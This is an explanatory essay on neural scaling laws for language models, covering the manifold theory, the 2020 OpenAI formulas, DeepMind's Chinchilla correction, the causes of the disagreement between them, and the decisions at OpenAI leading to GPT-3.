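The exponent is 4/d. In two dimensions, using four times as many regions cuts the loss sixteenfold, but in ten dimensions the same cut takes 1,024 times as many. When data vary in many ways, the exponent is therefore small and the loss falls slowly as models grow. The curve also stays smooth over a very wide range of model sizes, because even a modest gain in resolution requires an enormous increase in parameters.

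To test this, Sharma and Kaplan measured the exponent and the dimension separately. They built "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They calculated the exponent from how quickly the loss fell as the students got larger. To estimate the dimension, they recorded 12,000 sets of internal values from each student and compared each set's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. The measured exponents and dimensions agreed closely with the formula.

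A stricter test trained students on the sum of the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. The combined data have about nine dimensions, but a student can learn the two parts separately, so the theory implied that the harder part alone would set the exponent, and it did. The formula also worked for a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, though the power laws were less clear for other image collections.

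The theory worked much less well for language. The exponent for language models was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This does not contradict the theory, which allows the exponent to exceed 4/d when the data have some simplifying structure. But a dimension of 90 guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044, so the theory could not have predicted the curve for language models, which mattered most. The method for measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20 and usually gives too low a figure, so the true gap may be wider. Sharma and Kaplan said they did not know the cause.

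Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, placed the argument in a broader theory. Kaplan and Sharma were among the five authors, and the other three worked at Google. The theory separates two sources of loss:

- Variance-limited loss comes from chance. If a small model trains on ever more data, its loss approaches the best that model can achieve, and the remaining gap reflects which examples happened to be in the training set. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, whatever the data. A similar rule holds for very wide networks trained on a fixed set of examples.
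- Resolution-limited loss arises when only one resource is scarce. If the model is large enough and only data are short, each new example lets it divide the data manifold more finely. The exponent then depends on the intrinsic dimension, as Sharma and Kaplan had argued. The same reasoning applies when data are plentiful and the model is small.

In experiments on several kinds of network, the variance-limited exponents were close to one. To test what affects the resolution-limited exponent, the researchers merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, and the exponent stayed the same. Adding noise to the images changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the categories the network has to sort them into.

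Physicists often start from an infinitely large system and then calculate the corrections for a finite one, and they had applied this approach to learning long before. Around 1990, they used the mathematics of disordered magnets to calculate learning curves, which show how a network's error falls as it sees more examples. Bahri and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from that tradition, in one of their derivations, and cited studies of scaling in neural networks from 1989 and 1991. Physicists therefore had the tools and an interest in the question about thirty years before GPT-3, but the networks of the time were tiny, and theory could not replace the chips and text needed to train larger ones.

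Later work has used and questioned the 2021 theory. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applied it to models of molecules, found an exponent of about 0.54 for data, and inferred that the data had at least 7.4 dimensions. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argued that the two kinds of loss are not separate regimes, because one resource is always the bottleneck and has an exponent that depends on the data, while the others have an exponent of one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three competing explanations for resolution-limited scaling and called its causes poorly understood.

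A common alternative explanation is that the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the data. In text, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this explanation with data that contain no power laws. They generated a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, then produced sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link at random. They trained a small Transformer to predict the next point. Its loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with an average squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

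They then moved step by step towards real language. In the simplest text, each token depended only on the previous one, and the harder versions came from small language models with one or two layers. As the text became more realistic, the exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to about 0.5, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The structure of the data therefore affects how fast the loss falls as models grow, even though power laws appear without any special structure.

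These results weaken the data-manifold explanation for language. Barkeshli and colleagues pointed out that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth surface to divide. They also criticised fits that omit the floor below which the loss cannot fall, because the omission nearly halved the exponent in one set of models. Sharma and Kaplan used an exponent of 0.076, which came from a fit without a floor. If the true exponent were twice as large, the formula would imply a dimension of 26, even further from the measured 90.

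GPT-3 did not require any of this theory, which came after the measurements. A laboratory can extrapolate a trend without knowing what causes it. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without giving a complete cause. A theoretical idea did shape part of the 2020 paper, whose formula for combining model size and data assumed that the loss would change smoothly as the data became unlimited. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, other researchers have not adopted that formula. They did adopt the practice of measuring the curves and planning from them.

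### Method or talent

Amodei has explained the physicists' success by the youth of AI as a field, without mentioning any of these habits. When Midha asked him, in front of an audience of founders, what about a physicist's training had convinced him, he said that in some subjects, such as biology, which he had left, people need years to absorb what others already know. Because AI was young and moving fast, he argued, very talented generalists could often outperform people with long experience, and prior knowledge could even be a handicap. He saw physics as a place to find such generalists. He said Anthropic had hired a number of physicists and had statistics showing that this worked, but he gave no figures.

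Kaplan said in a 2023 interview that he came to AI with fresh eyes and without the field's "collective trauma", presumably the memory of earlier disappointments. Any newcomer, including a chemist or an economist, would have had that advantage.

The two explanations differ on who else could have found the laws. If the method was decisive, then without the physicists, machine-learning researchers would have kept comparing models at one size and tuning them by trial and error until someone trained in physics, or in another science with similar habits, found the laws. If talent and a fresh view were decisive, able people from any discipline would have found them at around the same time, given enough chips and the freedom to use them.

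The evidence suggests that the discovery itself did not require training in physics. Engineers at Baidu had published power laws for neural networks in 2017, and people outside the group had already developed much of the theory behind the batch-size paper, including parts of the noise-scale argument. The physicists' method still seems to have led them to take the measurements further, as when McCandlish and colleagues tested one formula on tasks ranging from handwritten digits to Dota. Testing across such a range gives people more reason to trust that a trend will continue beyond the measured data, and they needed that trust to decide to build a much larger model.

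Anthropic's hiring record cannot show whether training in physics made the difference, even if the statistics are as good as Amodei said. The company chose those physicists for their ability, and nobody has compared them with equally able computer scientists given the same problems and computing power.

Even if the method was essential, these four were not its only source. Dan Roberts, a quantum physicist who moved to OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* that AI now attracted physicists as the Manhattan Project had in the 1940s. He arrived after the scaling laws had made the field's direction clear, so his example is weaker evidence about 2018, when fewer physicists had reason to move. But Schulman, who had also studied physics, was already at OpenAI then and had access to the same models and chips.

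## What the 2020 scaling laws say, and what was later corrected

The 2020 paper predicted how far the loss would fall as a laboratory used more parameters, text or compute, and those predictions have remained fairly accurate. It also recommended how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. That recommendation was wrong, and laboratories that followed it built models too large for the text they trained on.

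### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues collected web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to up to October 2018. They kept only pages whose links had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that people found them worth reading. This left 20.3 million documents. The researchers held back 660 million tokens to measure the loss on text the models had not seen. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and ordinary web pages. As the models grew, the loss on these other texts fell along with the loss on the held-back text, and the difference between the two stayed roughly constant.

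A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in total, so the model went through the collection nearly six times. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warm-up) and then fell gradually to zero. Most runs used this schedule and batch size whether the model had a few thousand parameters or a billion, a choice that later turned out to matter.

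The researchers then varied one thing at a time. They trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and changed the number and width of the layers. A model's shape hardly affected its loss if the number of parameters stayed the same. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design used for GPT-2. Someone planning a larger model could therefore focus on its size and work out the details of its shape later.

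Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters as 12 × layers × width². For GPT-2's shape, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, that gives 1.47 billion. They left out the embeddings, a table that turns each of the 50,257 possible tokens into a list of numbers the model can work with. They did this because nearly all the models then fell on one line, whereas including the embeddings put models of different depths on separate lines.

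### The formulas

Each of the three basic laws applies when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations a second. The compute law assumes the best model size and a batch well below the critical batch size. A simpler fit to runs with the standard batch size gave an exponent of 0.057. The large constants change with the vocabulary, so their values have no deeper meaning.

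The 16% figure follows from the first formula, which predicts a loss of 3.37 for a model with 10 million parameters and 2.83 for one with 100 million. The second loss is 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, times the first.

In practice both parameters and text are limited, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint law:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. These differ a little from the values in the table because the researchers fitted all four together. Inside the brackets, the first term measures the shortage of parameters and the second measures the shortage of text. If one term is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one barely lowers the loss. The next table shows the losses the formula predicts.

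| Parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

With unlimited text, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 16%. With 2.2 billion tokens of text, the same increase lowers it by only 3%. In these experiments, a model could train on the same text repeatedly, and the researchers ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Past that point a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The researchers estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to keep overfitting in check.

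The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which likewise leaves out the details of the molecules. They also admitted that they could not tell when to trust the laws without a solid theory behind them.

### How to divide a budget

With compute fixed at C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss during training to the number of steps, S:

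L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of steps the run would need with very large batches. The first term is the loss that a model of this size would eventually reach, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Ten times as many steps cuts the second term by 83%, but ten times as many parameters cuts the first by only 16%. Early training therefore removes most of the extra loss quickly, and after that, compute lowers the loss more when it is used for a larger model. By this formula, the best time to stop is when the loss is still about 10% above its final level, but researchers usually continued until it was within about 2%. Stopping earlier, with a model 2.7 times as large, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

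The formula implied that the best model size grows as C^0.71. Direct measurement gave C^0.73, which means the number of tokens should grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. With a million times the compute, the model should be 24,000 times as large and the text only 42 times as long. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. The size did not have to be exact, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute.

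They noticed that this advice conflicted with their own law for data. If the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). Eventually the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. They suggested that language models might by then have learned everything they could reliably learn from text.

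That point was far beyond their own experiments, but GPT-3, published four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop-days. In hindsight, the conflict probably had a simpler explanation, that the recommended share of data was too small. If the number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, the data law allows the loss to fall almost as fast as C^(−0.05), and the two laws agree.

### Images, video and mathematics

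Nine months after the first paper, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the laws held outside language in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The earlier paper's four physics-trained authors all took part, as did Schulman. The team trained Transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The models predicted each piece of an image or video from the pieces before it, just as a language model predicts the next token.

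The loss followed a power law in every case, once the researchers added a constant:

L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because the data are partly random. The rest is the reducible loss, which a better model can remove.

The constant term in a scaling law can make it look as if larger models have stopped improving. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the fit was L = 3.12 + (80/N)^0.24, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters then has a loss of 3.22, and one with a billion has a loss of 3.14. The total loss falls by less than 3%, but the reducible part, which is the loss above 3.12, falls by 81%. Henighan and colleagues found that these small reductions in total loss could be useful. When they retrained their image models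 to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had almost stopped falling.

For language, even GPT-3's loss was too far above the lowest achievable loss for the researchers to estimate that minimum. The 2020 language laws cannot hold indefinitely because they have no constant term for this minimum and so predict that loss will approach zero.

The best model size grew with compute in a similar way for every kind of data, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. Henighan and colleagues called this agreement surprising and concluded that the dataset should grow much more slowly than the model. This result appeared to confirm the first paper's advice, but the same group had used similar methods in both studies and could have repeated the same mistakes.

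### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had under 100 million. They estimated the best model size in three ways:

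- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. The loss was high for models that were too small or too large, and the low point between them gave the best size. It grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the irreducible loss. This gave C^0.46.

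The split is nearly even because the fitted exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, are close. At the best split, moving a little compute from tokens to parameters does not change the loss, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, this exponent would be exactly one half, and a laboratory with four times the compute would double both the model size and the number of training tokens. In practice, the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter.

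The largest language models of the time were nowhere near that ratio.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

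As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its earlier model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Gopher did better on only four of the 62 tasks.

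Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included more of the test material, so they put less weight on the language-modelling tests. They also had only two large models to compare. Their curves bent slightly at high compute, so even their recommended model sizes might be too large.

The same rule applies to GPT-3, whose training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and C is 120N². Dividing the compute by 120 and taking the square root gives about 51 billion parameters, to be trained on 1 trillion tokens. That model would have been less than a third the size of GPT-3 and cheaper to run. A model with 175 billion parameters would have needed about 3.5 trillion tokens and nearly twelve times the compute OpenAI used.

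The misallocation did less harm than these figures suggest. DeepMind's formula gives a loss of 1.98 for GPT-3's size and amount of training text, and 1.94 for the 51-billion-parameter alternative. DeepMind used different text and a different vocabulary, so these losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. With the better split, about 45% of GPT-3's compute would have reached 1.98. By this estimate, the 2020 advice wasted about half of the compute, but the improvement from scaling up did not come from that advice.

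DeepMind's figures needed some correction too. Its third method gave the exponent a very narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, though the other two methods had given higher values. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data, disputed the confidence intervals and refitted the formula. The new constants imply an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other methods. By these constants, GPT-3 needed about 60% of the compute OpenAI used, so the waste may have been smaller than DeepMind's original figures implied.

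In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then recalculated the Chinchilla results with different versions of the models' parameter counts, and with errors they introduced deliberately. Some systematic errors made the best ratio of tokens to parameters drift as compute grew, but the main results held even with sizeable errors.

### Why the two studies disagreed

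Hoffmann and colleagues argued that OpenAI's learning rate schedule contributed to the wrong exponent. The schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, regardless of the training length being studied. After 5 billion tokens, the rate was therefore still high, and the model had a higher loss than if its training had been planned to end there. This made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the schedule affected the loss but did not test whether it changed the best model size.

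Two studies in 2024 found that the main causes lay elsewhere. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started with the missing embeddings. The embedding table grows with a model's width, while the rest grows much faster, so the table makes up most of a small model and almost none of a large one. They fitted the relation to DeepMind's models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

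where N excludes the embeddings.

| Parameters without embeddings | Total | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% |
| 175 billion | 175.3 billion | 0.2% |

Between the first and third rows, the parameter count without embeddings rises a thousandfold, but the total rises only about 180-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does for small models. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, then analysed them without counting the embeddings. Depending on which version of DeepMind's constants they used, the exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

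Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the error with real models at about the scale of the 2020 study in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They started from 0.88, the exponent that OpenAI had measured directly. Kaplan and colleagues had reduced this to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, using a theory that three of them had published in 2018. The physicists' earlier work had therefore already brought the exponent closer to the correct value. Porian and colleagues analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, changing one part of the method at a time.

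| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Settings close to OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size separately, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embeddings, it makes up a large share of a small model, so ignoring it understated the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra tokens to get past it, which hid how much more text the larger models could use. The batch was also too large for small models, which trained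 for only a few hundred steps.

Changing the learning-rate schedule, which was DeepMind's explanation for the discrepancy, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final version, which matched DeepMind's result, did not lower the learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference. These experiments point more strongly to the counting, the warm-up and the tuning than to measurements taken early in training, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives as the cause.

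Porian and colleagues noted that Henighan's study of images and video had the same problems with counting and warm-up. Its exponents near 0.7 were therefore weak support for the original advice. All of these errors shrink as models grow, so larger experiments would have revealed them. Looking for a simple law may also have contributed to the errors. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because the results then fell on a single line, which made the relation between compute and model size look steeper.

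The forecast of loss from compute needed much less correction. Porian and colleagues compared the lowest loss at each level of compute before and after their corrections, and the two curves almost coincided. Poor settings had made the small models look worse than they should, while leaving out some of the compute had made them appear to need less of it, and the errors happened to cancel out. A laboratory could therefore have used the 2020 paper to estimate well how much additional compute would reduce loss, even though it would have allocated that compute badly.

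### How researchers use the laws now

DeepMind's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for each token. Processing 10 trillion tokens with a model of Chinchilla's size takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla. A smaller model could use much less compute per token, even if it needed more training to reach the same loss.

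Developers therefore train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, as both *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) and *Agentic Large Language Models* explain. They can still use DeepMind's measurements to estimate how much extra training a smaller model needs, but the estimate is less certain far from the measured ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both joint laws to models trained at a single ratio and used them to predict the loss at others. On average, DeepMind's formula accounted for 78% of the variation and OpenAI's for 50%, though OpenAI's did worse partly because the fitting program sometimes failed to adjust its constants.

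Researchers had largely abandoned OpenAI's formula, but it may still be useful. *Skaling* (2026) combined OpenAI's way of linking parameters and text with DeepMind's separate exponents. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of DeepMind's formula. For predictions furthest from the fitted data, the two formulas were almost equally accurate.

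Researchers can also use the laws to check a training method. Porian and colleagues predicted the loss of a 901-million-parameter model from smaller runs, then trained the model once, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. Extrapolation worked well only when they had tuned the settings for each model size, so a poor prediction can be a sign of poor settings.

### What the loss does not predict

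A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves with the phrase "more is different", which physicists know as the title of a 1972 essay by Philip Anderson. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without indicating which technologies will appear. The loss is an average over billions of tokens, so it can hide a sudden improvement in a skill that few of them depend on.

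A small predicted drop in loss can accompany a large gain in benchmark score, as with GPT-3 and Gopher. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on the same number of tokens. By the 2020 law for parameters, that should lower the loss by less than 4%, yet Gopher scored 16 percentage points higher on MMLU. The companies used different text, which probably explains part of the gap, but the law doesn't include text quality either. Human forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best score would be 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that figure fifteen months early.

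Some qualities hardly change as the loss falls. Chinchilla's unprompted writing scored an average of 0.087 on an automatic test for insults, threats and hate speech, and Gopher's scored 0.081. In Henighan's mathematics experiments, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only as much as their better results on the training problems would suggest, so they had no additional ability to generalise.

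Many of the abilities people care about do not appear in small models, so small experiments are of limited help in predicting them. Porian and colleagues called predicting these abilities an important open problem.

### The price of a lower loss

Because the exponents are small, each improvement also takes far more compute than the last. Under the 2020 compute law, the loss L falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so the compute needed to reach a given loss rises as the 20th power of 1/L.

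| Cut in the loss | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 8.2 times |
| 20% | 87 times |
| 50% | About a million times |

Better training methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, but unless they also change the exponent, each further reduction in loss by the same proportion still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The charts' logarithmic axes make this easy to overlook.

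The exponents are larger if the irreducible loss is left out. By DeepMind's formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The compute needed for further improvement still grows steeply, and no amount of it can bring the total loss below the irreducible loss.

Such a law can still justify a large investment if the current budget is small and a modest gain in prediction is very valuable. Training GPT-3 took about 1,500 times as much compute as training a model of GPT-2's size on one pass through OpenAI's 2020 text. The compute law predicted a 31% lower loss for that increase.

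## From the curves to GPT-3

To build GPT-3, a much larger model, OpenAI needed more than a forecast of the loss. Someone had to propose the model, the company's leaders had to approve it, and Microsoft had to supply the computer. If OpenAI settled on the plan before anyone there had measured the curves, then the curves can only have supported a decision the company had already made.

### Belief in scale before the measurements

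Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist, believed in larger networks before the company started. Amodei met him around that time and recalled in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that one of the first things Sutskever told him was, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that a network will keep improving if researchers give it good data and enough room, and keep its arithmetic stable.

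Amodei had seen this at Baidu without realising it was unusual. He added layers to the speech network, trained it for longer and varied how many times he reused the same data, and the results changed in a consistent way. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until Sutskever's remark made him think it might be more general, and by 2017 he had seen it in Dota and robotics too. He called it beginner's luck, because Baidu had plenty of data and chips and just wanted the best system he could build, whereas a young academic has to make a name with a clever new idea.

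Amodei's story is easier to believe because he credits someone else, and a document from the time supports it. In the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues described Sutskever as "an early advocate for scaling large generative likelihood models", which are models that learn to give real text or images a high probability. The belief in scaling was older still, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern attributes it to a few pioneers of neural networks and some later deep learning researchers.

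Amodei wrote his own version in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he never released. He described it in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). In the document, he argued that clever techniques matter little, and that progress depends on about seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that a system can pursue without limit, and two ways of keeping the calculations stable. Predicting the next token and winning a game are both such objectives. The document was not specifically about language models, and his description does not suggest that it contained a formula.

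Its date is uncertain. Amodei told Patel that he wrote it in 2017, but also that GPT-1, which was released in June 2018, "had just come out". He also remembered Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have been thinking of results that colleagues saw before its release. Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* dates it to around 2018. Either way, Amodei wrote it before GPT-2.

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much compute went into the best-known AI systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Amodei and Hernandez did not measure how much the systems improved with more compute, a relationship the scaling laws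 later described for language models.

### From GPT-1 to the Microsoft machine

Amodei already suspected that predicting the next word could teach a model a great deal. To continue a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, a model has to keep track of what each believes. But he told Patel that Radford's work on GPT-1 convinced him. The same model could do well at many tasks besides predicting text after some extra training on each one, known as fine-tuning. Ngo describes GPT-1 as mainly Radford's and Sutskever's project.

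GPT-1 had about 100 million parameters and was trained on a narrow range of writing. Amodei recalled that the training text was mostly fan fiction, perhaps a billion words, and said the model did not generalize well to other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI used web pages linked from Reddit and a model about fifteen times as large. Amodei recalled giving it a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He attributed the improvement to the breadth of the text as well as the model's size.

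Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* has the fullest account of how the two men divided the work. Radford gathered a larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models. Many colleagues had doubted that language was a promising route to general intelligence, and GPT-2 made them reconsider. The robotics team's problems also helped change their minds, because its mechanical hand kept breaking down, which made robotics look slow and expensive by comparison.

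GPT-2 was the turning point for Amodei too. He told Midha that it could translate a sentence into French after seeing five examples, though so badly that looking up each word in a dictionary might have been better. He said his group "really, really believed" that this ability would improve with size, while some people saw only a poor translator. In 2026 he gave Patel a more modest figure, a chance of about 50% that what he saw in 2019 would continue. That is probably closer to how he felt than the version he gave a room of founders. A researcher could still reasonably make a large bet at those odds if he thought success would mean general intelligence.

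OpenAI needed money for this bet. Hao reports that Microsoft's executives were ready to invest by early 2019, except for Bill Gates, who cared little for Dota or robotics and wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a small group of researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2. The demonstration persuaded him enough that he did not oppose the deal, and in July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment, which helped to pay for OpenAI's next language model.

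Microsoft was also about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to use all of them on a single language model. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a large number. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the leadership backed him. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling Transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

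Published sources support only part of this. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained GPT-3 on V100s in "part of" a cluster provided by Microsoft, but they did not give the number of chips. Ngo repeats the figure of 10,000, but he draws on Hao's book, so he may not be an independent source.

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days to train. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at a quarter of that speed would finish the training in roughly twelve days, while a thousand would take nearly four months. OpenAI did not strictly need the whole machine, but researchers would have been far less willing to try if each attempt took four months.

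### The order of events

The scaling study and the plan for GPT-3 overlapped. Kaplan and colleagues collected their text up to October 2018, so they cannot have begun the published measurements much before then. They published in January 2020, but wrote in a footnote that a similar study by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, posted in September 2019, had appeared "after this work was completed". They may have overstated how early they finished, and OpenAI may have continued refining its results, but the main measurements were probably complete by that autumn.

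| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 or 2018 | Amodei writes the "big blob" document | Conflicting recollections |
| May 2018 | *AI and Compute* | Publication |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | Publication |
| After October 2018 | Scaling measurements on the final text collection | Kaplan and colleagues |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Publication |
| April 2019 | Demonstration for Gates | Hao |
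| July 2019 | Microsoft invests | Announcement |
| 2019, month unknown | Amodei proposes using all 10,000 chips | Hao |
| Probably by September 2019 | Main scaling measurements complete | Footnote by Kaplan and colleagues |
| January 2020 | Scaling-law paper | Publication |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | Publication |

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper only four months after the scaling laws paper, so much of the planning, coding and text collection must have come before the laws were published. The team also used news stories from early 2020 to test whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing, so it had a working model within weeks or months of publishing the curves. Some accounts date the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when OpenAI presented it at a conference, which makes it appear that the company spent most of a year acting on the laws.

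The people who made the decision already had the scaling results, so publishing them did not cause it, though the private measurements could have. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and the group who later founded Anthropic were among the first to recognise the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI planned and built GPT-3 in the same years, so his dates do not show whether the group recognised the laws before the decision was made.

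### What the curves changed

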